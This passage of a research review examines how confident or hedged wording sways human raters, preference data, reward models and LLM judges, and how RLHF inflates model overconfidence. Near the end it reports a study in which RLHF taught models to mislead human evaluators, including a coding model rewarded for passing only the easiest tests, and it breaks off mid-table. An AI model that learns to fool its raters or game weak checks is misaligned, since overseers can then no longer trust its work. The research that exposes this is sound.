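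Raters reported errors in 4.3% of baseline texts and 2.2% of assertive ones. With about 300 texts for each tone, that is a difference of roughly six texts and could easily be chance. The difference between 2.2% for assertive texts and 7.1% for cautious ones is much harder to explain by chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that raters treat assertive and cautious texts differently, and weaker evidence that making an ordinary text more assertive hides its errors.

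The instructions changed the content of the texts as well as their tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so their remaining errors may have been different and perhaps easier to spot. Cautious models also refused far more often. Leaving out the refusals removed about a quarter of the cautious texts, and the remaining requests may have been easier. Hosking and colleagues report that their conclusions don't change significantly when refusals are included, but this doesn't account for the difference in content.

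A better test would keep the content fixed and change only the wording. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley's puzzle experiment came close to this. People accepted fewer wrong moves when the message contained a hedge, which supports the idea that a hedge makes people more suspicious of an error. But the experiment didn't test strengtheners, and accepting a move in a game is a different task from marking factual errors in a text.

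Raters in the 2023 experiment were told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, but they probably didn't do much checking. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median rater earned more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater spent less than three minutes reading two texts, checking both for seven kinds of error and giving each an overall score. Raters with more time, or better pay for finding errors, might have been much harder to mislead.

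Expertise might help as well. The researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors at baseline as the raters reported, though they may have spent longer looking. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts with online workers directly. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one online worker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. However, a single dissenting worker was enough for a conversation to count toward the 48%, and the result may not carry over to factual errors because empathy is a matter of interpretation.

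To measure how well raters detect errors, researchers would need to know which reported errors are real and which errors every rater missed. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, uses a suitable procedure. Native speakers from four countries and two LLM judges first mark errors independently, so that the models can suggest errors that people may have missed. Human raters then check each other's marks and those of the models. Researchers could apply this procedure to assertive and cautious versions of the same answers to see whether raters overlook errors in one version or imagine them in the other.

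### What the correlation with quality shows

The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is separate from the error counts. Different people gave the two scores, so the correlation can't come from individual raters marking everything high or low. But the assertiveness question was headed "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the text was. A well-argued text is persuasive even if its tone is modest, so some of the correlation may just mean that good texts persuade people.

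The ambiguous heading affects Hosking and colleagues' finding that texts with higher assertiveness scores had fewer reported errors, whether or not the model had an instruction about tone. It doesn't affect the comparison of error counts between tones, because that comparison depends on the hidden instructions rather than on anyone's score for assertiveness.

Complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with quality, and raters tended to see complex texts as more assertive than simple ones. The correlations of assertiveness and complexity with quality therefore overlap, and neither isolates the effect of one feature. They also don't show how a text's score would change if someone made it more assertive and changed nothing else.

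A reward model may still learn from such a correlation to score assertive answers higher, whatever the cause. Hosking and colleagues offer only a preliminary comparison to suggest whether training then makes an assistant more assertive. In it, Llama 2 was more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality.

### Complexity, length and formatting

Complex language, unlike an assertive tone, did not appear to hide errors from raters, although Hosking and colleagues expected technical vocabulary to make a text seem knowledgeable and therefore true. Raters reported factual errors in 4.4% of the complex texts and 5.1% of the simple ones, while the researchers found them in 18.6% and 25.0%. The raters' rate was 24% of the researchers' rate for complex texts and 20% for simple ones, close to the 21% at baseline. This makes the effect of tone more convincing, because the same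 procedure could have produced a difference for complexity and didn't.

Raters did prefer longer texts, until repetition became a problem. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Extra length was associated with a much better chance of winning when the answers were short, but with little difference when they were already long.

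Sites of this kind turn votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry rule, and many now adjust for style by adding a term to it:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The style difference might be in length or the amount of bold text, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning after controlling for the model's general strength. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding out what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style.

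Individual features have modest effects. In the French data, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning after the researchers accounted for length and language. That raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary raised it to 53.9%. Two of the three readability measures had no significant effect and the third had only a small one, which fits the weak results for processing fluency in psychology. More bold text improved the odds by 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3% in longer conversations. This doesn't prove that people learned to ignore bold text, because they chose for themselves whether to continue.

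Small preferences can decide close comparisons between models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked visitors to compare assistants trained by AI agents, and included NVIDIA's own version of the same model as a reference. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. NVIDIA's version led the best of the agents' models by 1,182 points to 1,161, but by only 1,095 to 1,094 after adjustment for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had found that a similar adjustment changed the order of models on Chatbot Arena, the site that became LMArena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

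The longer or more heavily formatted answers may have been more complete or better organised, so people were not necessarily wrong to prefer them. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the French rankings with seven benchmarks of model ability. If style had obscured the models' real abilities, adjusting for formatting should have brought the rankings closer to the benchmarks. Instead, the adjustment moved them slightly further from all seven, though each difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

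These leaderboards are also of little use for studying assertiveness, because they adjust for features that a program can count. The closest of these is how positive an answer sounds. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by LMArena (now Arena), reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the rankings after an adjustment for positive tone, emoji and other aspects of style, while Claude 3.7 rose. But an answer can sound positive and still be uncertain, as in "I'd love to help, but I'm not sure!" Arena also warns that positive answers may actually be better.

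### Newer models and pickier raters

Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, and people have since had years of practice reading AI answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that visitors to a comparison site have become more likely to vote that both answers are bad, even after accounting for changes in the models, the questions and the interface. These votes now make up 17% of the total. Today's raters may therefore be harder to impress than those of 2023, though they could still miss factual errors such as wrong dates.

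Practice doesn't seem to have stopped raters from relying on appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to evaluate several chatbots in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, like the workers in the mismatched-answer test. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The study didn't vary tone while holding content fixed, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to confident wording.

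The tone of newer models' answers gives raters little help in deciding what to check. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, but only 2.1% were openly assertive. Most errors were neutral in tone, closer to Hosking and colleagues' baseline than to their authoritative texts. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a rater would have some reason to check the hedged answers first, but checking only those would miss three quarters of the wrong answers.

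## The penalty on hedged answers in preference data and reward models

Raters may mark down an answer for expressing doubt even when they find no mistake in it. Training on these ratings teaches an assistant to drop phrases like "I think". If raters also favor expressions of certainty, the assistant learns to add phrases like "I'm certain".

### Hedges and strengtheners in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for both tendencies in four public collections of preference data. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used these collections to train a reward model. Two came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The fourth was synthetic, so its labels may reveal little about human raters. The researchers counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained each kind of wording:

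| Wording | Chosen texts | Rejected texts | Chance that a text with this wording was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 52.9% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52.0% |

Strengtheners were slightly more common in the rejected texts than in the chosen ones, so these collections show no sign that raters preferred certainty. Hedges were also more common in the rejected texts, which fits a penalty on doubt. But the last column, which is derived from the other two, shows that hedges were only a little more associated with rejection than strengtheners were.

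The better evidence for a penalty on hedging comes from pairs in which the two texts used different kinds of wording. Raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain texts. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners.

These gaps are small. If "8% less often" means eight percentage points, strengtheners won 54 of every 100 such comparisons and hedges won 46, the same split that produced a score gap of 0.16 in the imaginary Dodoma ratings. If it means a relative 8%, the split is closer to 52 and 48.

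The gaps are also not very consistent with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between plain and hedged texts should equal the gap between plain texts and those with strengtheners plus the gap between those with strengtheners and hedged ones, or about 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34. Plain texts should then beat hedged ones by about 17 points, but they won by only 9. Chance may explain some of the mismatch, but the texts in these pairs also differed in much more than a few words of hedging.

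One likely difference is correctness, which the counts don't control for. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of chat models, 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. Suppose raters have no feelings about tone. In a share d of pairs they can tell whether each answer is right, and they choose the right one if there is only one. Otherwise they toss a coin. Strengtheners would still beat hedges by:

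lead = d × (0.53 − 0.32) = 0.21 × d

An eight-point lead requires d to be about 0.38, so raters who could judge correctness in about 38% of pairs would produce the whole gap even if they didn't dislike hedges. The counts can't rule out this explanation, but it is only a possibility, because the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions and many of the texts in the preference data were summaries or conversations.

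### A reward model's scores for opening phrases

Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these collections. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with differently worded answers. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82, and answers with hedges −1.86.

The reward model's scores put the wordings in the same order as the preference data, but with far larger gaps. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain wording. Adding a strengthener to a plain statement lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than the 2.7 points lost by replacing the strengthener with a hedge. People in the trivia study relied on plain statements and strengtheners almost equally, so the scores did not simply follow how much people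 trusted each phrase.

However, the paper describes each response as a phrase such as "I think it's", apparently without naming a capital city. The advantage is that no response could be more correct than another, but reward models learn from complete answers, and their scores for unfinished sentences may not mean much. Many of the hedges in the study were also unusually heavy, such as "I don't know, maybe it's", which is close to a refusal.

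Later results for the same reward model suggest that the probe exaggerated the penalty. Fein and colleagues gave the model complete but incorrect answers with and without a hedge, and it scored the direct version higher in 61% to 73% of pairs, depending on the test. If a penalty of almost six points had carried over to complete answers, the direct version would have scored higher in nearly every pair.

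### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng and colleagues found a way to vary confidence while keeping the answer fixed. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. They told the reward model that answers should end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then added random scores themselves. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. They compared four conditions:

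- The original pairs, with no confidence scores.
- The better answer with a low score against the worse answer with a high one.
- Two copies of the better answer, one with a high score and one with a low score.
- Two copies of the worse answer, one with a high score and one with a low score.

The main results cover the conventional reward model ArmoRM and a model trained with DPO, which can also rate answers. Both usually rated the better answer higher in the original pairs. They preferred the worse answer much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one. When the two answers were identical, both models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score.

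Favouring high confidence makes sense for a good answer. The copies of the worse answer are more revealing, because a reward model that could recognise a bad answer should have favoured the copy with low confidence. However, an answer can lose a comparison because it is rude or incomplete rather than wrong, and high confidence in its facts might still be justified.

The test also can't show whether a reward model rewards high confidence or penalizes low confidence, because it compares an answer marked "Confidence: 9" with the same answer marked "Confidence: 2" and never compares either with the unmarked answer. A model that only penalized low confidence would give the same result. Counting wins also hides the size of the preference, since a version wins whether its reward is higher by a hundredth of a point or by five points.

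In a similar test on newer reward models, Fein and colleagues replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because they had found that some models favoured particular numbers. They measured whether a reward model's preferred confidence label was higher when the model had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of five models, between 0.07 and 0.27 for three others and almost exactly zero for the OpenAssistant model. In the best reward models, confidence is therefore correlated with correctness, but only weakly.

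### Direct wrong answers against hedged right ones

Fein and colleagues' main test of hedging used ordinary language. On questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, they compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Three of the five reward models were from the Skywork family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were a model from the research institute AllenAI and the older OpenAssistant model.

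| Reward model | How often it preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated directly | Fall in accuracy when the right answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 27% to 39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 2% to 10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3% to 24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 6% to 63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 1% to 10% | 27.1 points |

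The ranges cover the four collections of questions. Fein and colleagues rank a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong answer, but in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and collection, the direct answer scored higher more often. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where the hedged answer scored higher 63% of the time.

The right-hand column concerns pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score, and it fell when the researchers hedged the right answer and left the wrong one direct. The paper gives the average fall as "22.6%", but this appears to mean percentage points, because it matches the average of the five models' falls, which the paper gives in points. The published rates imply that average accuracy fell from about 66% to about 44%, whereas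 a relative fall of 22.6% would have left it at about 51%. On average, then, the reward models did worse than chance when only the right answer was hedged.

The researchers added the hedges themselves, so this result, unlike the counts in the preference data, can't be due to hedged answers being wrong more often. Fein and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that it was due to reward models ranking answers incorrectly, by separating the questions on which a model ranked the right answer above a wrong one from those on which it did the reverse.

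When a reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one, hedging the right answer should make it more acceptable to the model. The leading Skywork model hardly changed its behaviour. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't. The AllenAI model differed more between the two cases, at 96% and 82% on MMLU and 85% and 24% on PlausibleQA. The PlausibleQA result is how a reward model should behave, and it shows that reward models need not severely penalise every hedge.

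The test doesn't show whether the penalty was specific to doubt. The hedge added seven words before the answer, and a reward model might give a lower score to an answer with any preamble. The four newer models did penalise long-winded answers in another of Fein and colleagues' experiments, although those answers were hundreds of words long. Adding a confident preamble, such as "I'm entirely sure, and I know that the answer is...", would separate the two explanations. This is worth trying because strengtheners also lowered the reward a lot in Zhou and colleagues' probe.

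### Hedging and vagueness

A hedged answer can be specific, though people sometimes call such answers vague. "I think it's Dodoma" is hedged but specific, so a reader can easily check it. "Tanzania's capital plays an important role in the country's political and economic life" contains almost nothing to check, even though it shows no hint of doubt.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied vagueness in this second sense, along with length, list formatting, jargon and agreement with the user. Their example of a vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". A specific answer would explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten by the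 model. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models.

The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of the human judges on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but the direction also differs, since people's choices leaned slightly against the features and the model's leaned towards them.

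Three of the researchers made the human judgements on vagueness, because the questions were about language technology and needed expert knowledge. They agreed with one another more often than the online workers who judged the other features, but they knew what the study was about and had reason to dislike vague answers. A busy rater who knew little about the subject might have liked a broad overview more. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may do well in preference data because they are harder to prove false.

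Reward models that penalise hedges and favour vagueness could train an assistant that doesn't know a fact to make broad statements nobody could call wrong, instead of saying "I think". Such an assistant might seem cautious, but its answers wouldn't warn readers that it was unsure. Nobody has yet compared hedged and vague versions of the same answer, so it isn't clear which would score higher, or how either would compare with a direct guess.

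### LLM judges and hedged answers

Much preference data now comes from LLM judges, so their reactions to hedges can affect training as well. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. In one part, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to say whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers added 20 common strengtheners and 20 common hedges from Zhou and colleagues' lists without changing the facts. For right answers by GPT-4, five judges gave these results:

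| Judge | Plain answers marked correct | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges most impaired the judgments of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, although both were given the reference answer. Both models also rejected more wrong answers when those answers were hedged. Llama 3 8B rejected 47% of the plain wrong answers and 87% of the hedged ones, because it was more likely to call any hedged answer wrong, not because it had become better at finding errors.

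Strengtheners slightly lowered most judges' scores for right answers, as they had in Zhou and colleagues' probe. Some of the drop may be due to awkward wording, as in the benchmark's example "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

Nine people did a version of the same task on 100 answers, with three people assigned to each wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers, 87.3% on those with strengtheners and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The experiment shows that people with an answer key can judge whether an answer is correct without being distracted by its tone, which is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that human judges aren't biased against expressions of uncertainty. The researchers didn't ask which answer people liked better, and raters who label preference data usually have no answer key. The result is therefore compatible with the lean against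 hedged answers in Zhou and colleagues' preference data, whether or not those raters disliked hedges.

Another experiment was closer to an ordinary preference comparison, because the judge had no reference answer and one, both or neither of the answers could be right. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%. The hedges lowered GPT-4o's score on the Bradley-Terry scale by about 1.6 points, roughly nine times the gap between plain and hedged texts in the preference data. Hedges had barely changed the same judge's ratings when it had a reference answer, which suggests that a reference answer reduces the penalty on hedging for LLM judges as well as for people.

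Later tests have had mixed results. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers, giving confident ones an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Every model favored the confident answers. But a human interviewer might do the same, and confidence may be relevant to some jobs in a way it isn't to a factual question like what the capital of Tanzania is.

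*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how much the judges' verdicts changed. With a standard prompt, the probability of the verdict shifted by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 8 to 14 points with one alternative prompting method and almost disappeared with another, so the same judge can look biased or unbiased depending on its instructions. The result is one of the few signs that assertive wording alone can help an answer, since answers with strengtheners mostly fared worse in EMBER.

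The strongest recent AI judges usually choose the right answer over a confident wrong one when the facts are clear. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They made the wrong answer in each pair assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the right one hesitant ("It is possible that..."). With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Fake citations misled the judges much more often than confident wording did. When the wrong answers cited invented studies, Claude chose correctly 78.8% of the time, Gemma 51.0% and gpt-oss 71.2%.

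These judges did far better than the reward models in Fein and colleagues' test, but they may have had an easier task. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the judges could have learned many of the answers in training. They could also reason before deciding, whereas a conventional reward model produces only a number. Because the judges always chose the right answer when they could identify it, the test couldn't detect a bias against hedges that was too weak to outweigh an error they had identified. Such a bias would matter more on questions the judges couldn't answer, or when both answers were right.

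### Whether reward models copy the lean or add to it

A reward model could penalise hedged answers because it learned a bias against them from its training labels, because it exaggerated that bias, or because the language model it was built from already had one. The remedy would depend on the cause, since changing the labels would help if the bias came from them but not if the underlying model would reintroduce it.

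Hedged texts won about 46% of their comparisons in human preference data but only 1% to 10% in some of Fein and colleagues' tests of reward models. These percentages measure different things, so the difference doesn't by itself show that reward models exaggerate the human preference. Suppose 54% of raters prefer "It's Dodoma" to "I think it's Dodoma", and a reward model learns the score gap of 0.16 that exactly matches this preference. The plain version will then win 100% of the model's comparisons, because the model's scores don't reproduce the variation between raters.

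The size of the score gap is a better measure. Here, a gap much larger than 0.16 would mean that the reward model had exaggerated the preference. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points, which suggests that the penalty is substantial, since it was often large enough to cancel a right answer's lead over a wrong one. But this isn't conclusive either, because a small penalty could do the same if the reward model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

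A reward model can learn a preference from raters' choices that the raters don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues found an example with jargon. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When people compared versions of the same answer, they chose the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, much closer to the figure from the training data. A plausible explanation is that jargon often appeared in answers that were better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Similarly, if raters reject hedged answers because many of them are wrong, a reward model may learn to penalise the hedging itself.

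Some evidence suggests that preference labels aren't the whole explanation. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contains numerical confidence scores, so the reward models they tested had little chance to learn directly how raters felt about "Confidence: 9". The models must have generalised from other kinds of confident language or inherited the preference from the language model they were built on. The relation between vagueness and raters' choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, and it doesn't obviously explain why the reward models favoured vague answers either.

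However, the underlying model can't explain everything. The AllenAI model and the leading Skywork model are both built on Llama 3.1 8B but had different preference training. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones 63% of the time, and the Skywork model did so 8% of the time. The two Skywork models of the same size share a training process but are built on different language models. Their rates on PlausibleQA were 8% and 24%, a wider gap than on most other questions, but still much closer to each other than to the AllenAI model's rate. Three models are too few to establish where the bias came from, and Fein and colleagues didn't design the comparison to do so.

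An experiment could separate the explanations by using pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge. Many people would judge each pair, and researchers would compare the score gap implied by their choices with the reward model's. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied the preference data) introduces JudgeBiasBench, whose design could help because it separates bias from ordinary mistakes. The benchmark alters a feature such as assertiveness without changing correctness, and measures bias only on pairs that the judge originally got right. For example, a judge shows bias if it rejects 7 as the square root of 36 but accepts it once "undoubtedly" is added. If it accepts 7 without the added word, it has made an ordinary mistake.

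Researchers could then train several reward models on the same preference data, each built on a different language model. They could train a second set after balancing the labels so that hedged and plain answers won equally often at each level of correctness. If the penalty disappeared in the second set, it came from the labels. If it remained and varied with the underlying language model, the labels were not its only source.

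## What training on these rewards does to a model's confidence

Training can pass a reward model's bias against hedges on to the assistant and make it much larger. The assistant learns to give the answers that score highest, rather than to hedge as often as raters would like, so a small difference in score can change its wording a great deal.

### How a small lean grows

In the reinforcement-learning step, the developer usually tries to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The penalty is β (beta), a positive number that the developer chooses, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For any prompt, the best possible model under this rule is:

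π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π*(y) is the probability after ideal training. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, the penalty is weak and training changes the probabilities a lot.

Hedging is a simple enough case to work out directly. Suppose answers differ only in whether they contain a hedge, and a hedge lowers the reward by g. If the starting model hedges a share h₀ of its answers, training looks for the share h that maximizes:

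−g × h − β × [h × ln(h / h₀) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))]

The first term is the reward lost to hedging, and the rest is the KL penalty. At the maximum, the slope with respect to h is zero, which gives:

h / (1 − h) = h₀ / (1 − h₀) × exp(−g / β)

If raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 54 times in 100 and β is 0.1, a model that hedges 40% of its answers before training will hedge about 12% of them afterward. The reward gap g is 0.16, so exp(−g/β) = exp(−1.6), or about 0.20. Multiplying the original odds of a hedge, 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, by this factor lowers them to about 0.13.

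The same raters, with the same mild preference, can have very different effects on hedging depending on β. With β at 1, training would multiply the odds of a hedge by the ratio of the raters' choices, 46/54, and hedging would fall only to 36%. With β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds by (46/54)¹⁰, or about a fifth. With β at 0.05, the exponent is 20, and hedging would fall below 3%.

The example assumes that a hedge lowers the reward by 0.16 on every question and that hedged and plain answers otherwise earn the same reward. A reward model that could detect wrong answers might penalise hedges less on hard questions, or even reward them. The example also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers often stop earlier. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

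It also assumes that the reward model learned the raters' preference exactly. If the reward model had learned the 5.9-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found between plain and hedged opening phrases, hedging would fall from 40% to about 0.2% even with β at 1.

DPO aims for the same optimum. Leng and colleagues rearrange the formula so that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Someone with the model from before and after training could therefore estimate the reward gap from the change in hedging. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar chain for uncritical agreement with the user, in which preference data tilts the rewards and the tilted rewards change the model's behaviour.

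### Models before and after training

Leng and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Both models gave a wide range of scores before this training and mostly high ones after it.

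A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated if its accuracy also rises. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested both on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their results were mixed, although they conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. For Llama, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral without step-by-step reasoning, it rose in five of six, by less than two percentage points each time.

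Accuracy helps explain the Llama results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Llama's average confidence was about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. It therefore gave almost the highest possible score both times, and its calibration improved because more of its answers were right.

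The same sum rises in all twelve Llama comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points, so most of the overconfidence existed before reinforcement learning began. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the starting model was right 41% of the time and had an average confidence of about 87%.

The effect was much larger when Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama's average confidence on TruthfulQA was then about 99%, compared with 89% after ordinary PPO, while its accuracy was 44%. Its scores also became less informative. On CommonsenseQA, the probability that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one, counting ties as half, fell from 58% to 51%; random scores would give 50%.

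Llama's confidence rose most when the training answers contained scores such as "Confidence: 9", which a reward model can reward directly only if they appear in the answers. This is the best evidence in the study that the reward model's bias reaches the assistant. But Mistral, trained with a different reward model, barely changed in calibration when the training answers were varied in the same way. The results for DPO were also mixed, with expected calibration error (ECE) higher than the starting model's in six comparisons and lower in six.

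A rise in confidence can improve calibration. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three small open models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. On easy science questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 49% but was right 82% of the time. The tuned version was right equally often and stated 90%, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 33 points to 8.5.

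On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, tuning raised Llama's confidence from 48% to 92% but its accuracy only from 64% to 68%. The model went from being underconfident by 16 percentage points to being overconfident by 24. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three.

The probabilities that the models computed for their own answers became worse calibrated in all nine. For Mistral on MMLU, the ECE rose from 1.2 points to 22.3. An untuned model has only learned to continue text, so its stated confidence may not mean much, and the computed probabilities are probably a fairer comparison. Proskurina and colleagues tested only the original and finished models, so they can't tell whether preference training or earlier fine-tuning on example answers caused the change.

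Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one fine-tuned and then trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, but the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base models and its chat models, which had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF.

This result is compatible with the preference data, in which raters chose plain statements over strengtheners, because most of the prompts in this test explicitly asked for an expression of certainty or doubt, which made a plain statement a poor response. When the choice is between a strengthener and a hedge, training favors the strengthener as long as raters dislike hedges more. In the preference data, the gap between the two was also about 0.16, and with β at 0.1 it would multiply the ratio of strengtheners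 to hedges by five.

Across the nine chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a hedge. When they asked only the question, no more than about 5% of answers had either. The balance varied between models. Claude 2 used strengtheners and hedges more evenly, and two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more often than they used strengtheners. Training on human feedback therefore doesn't always lead a model to use more strengtheners than hedges.

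Hosking and colleagues found Llama 2 13B more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in much more than their training method. Both models learned from human preference scores, but only Llama 2 went through the step in which a model generates new answers and receives rewards for them. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen without human ratings.

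Llama 2 wasn't always assertive either. When asked for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, it warned that making the drink might be illegal in some places and suggested buying something else, while Command just gave a recipe.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Training on ratings could also teach a model to make mistakes that raters don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge a model's work before and after training.

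One task used questions from the QuALITY collection about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but reading it all at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

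The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A correct judgement made with full confidence earned $9.

The researchers trained the question-answering model, Llama 2 7B, with two reward models. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

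Each comparison covered 250 questions, and the raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
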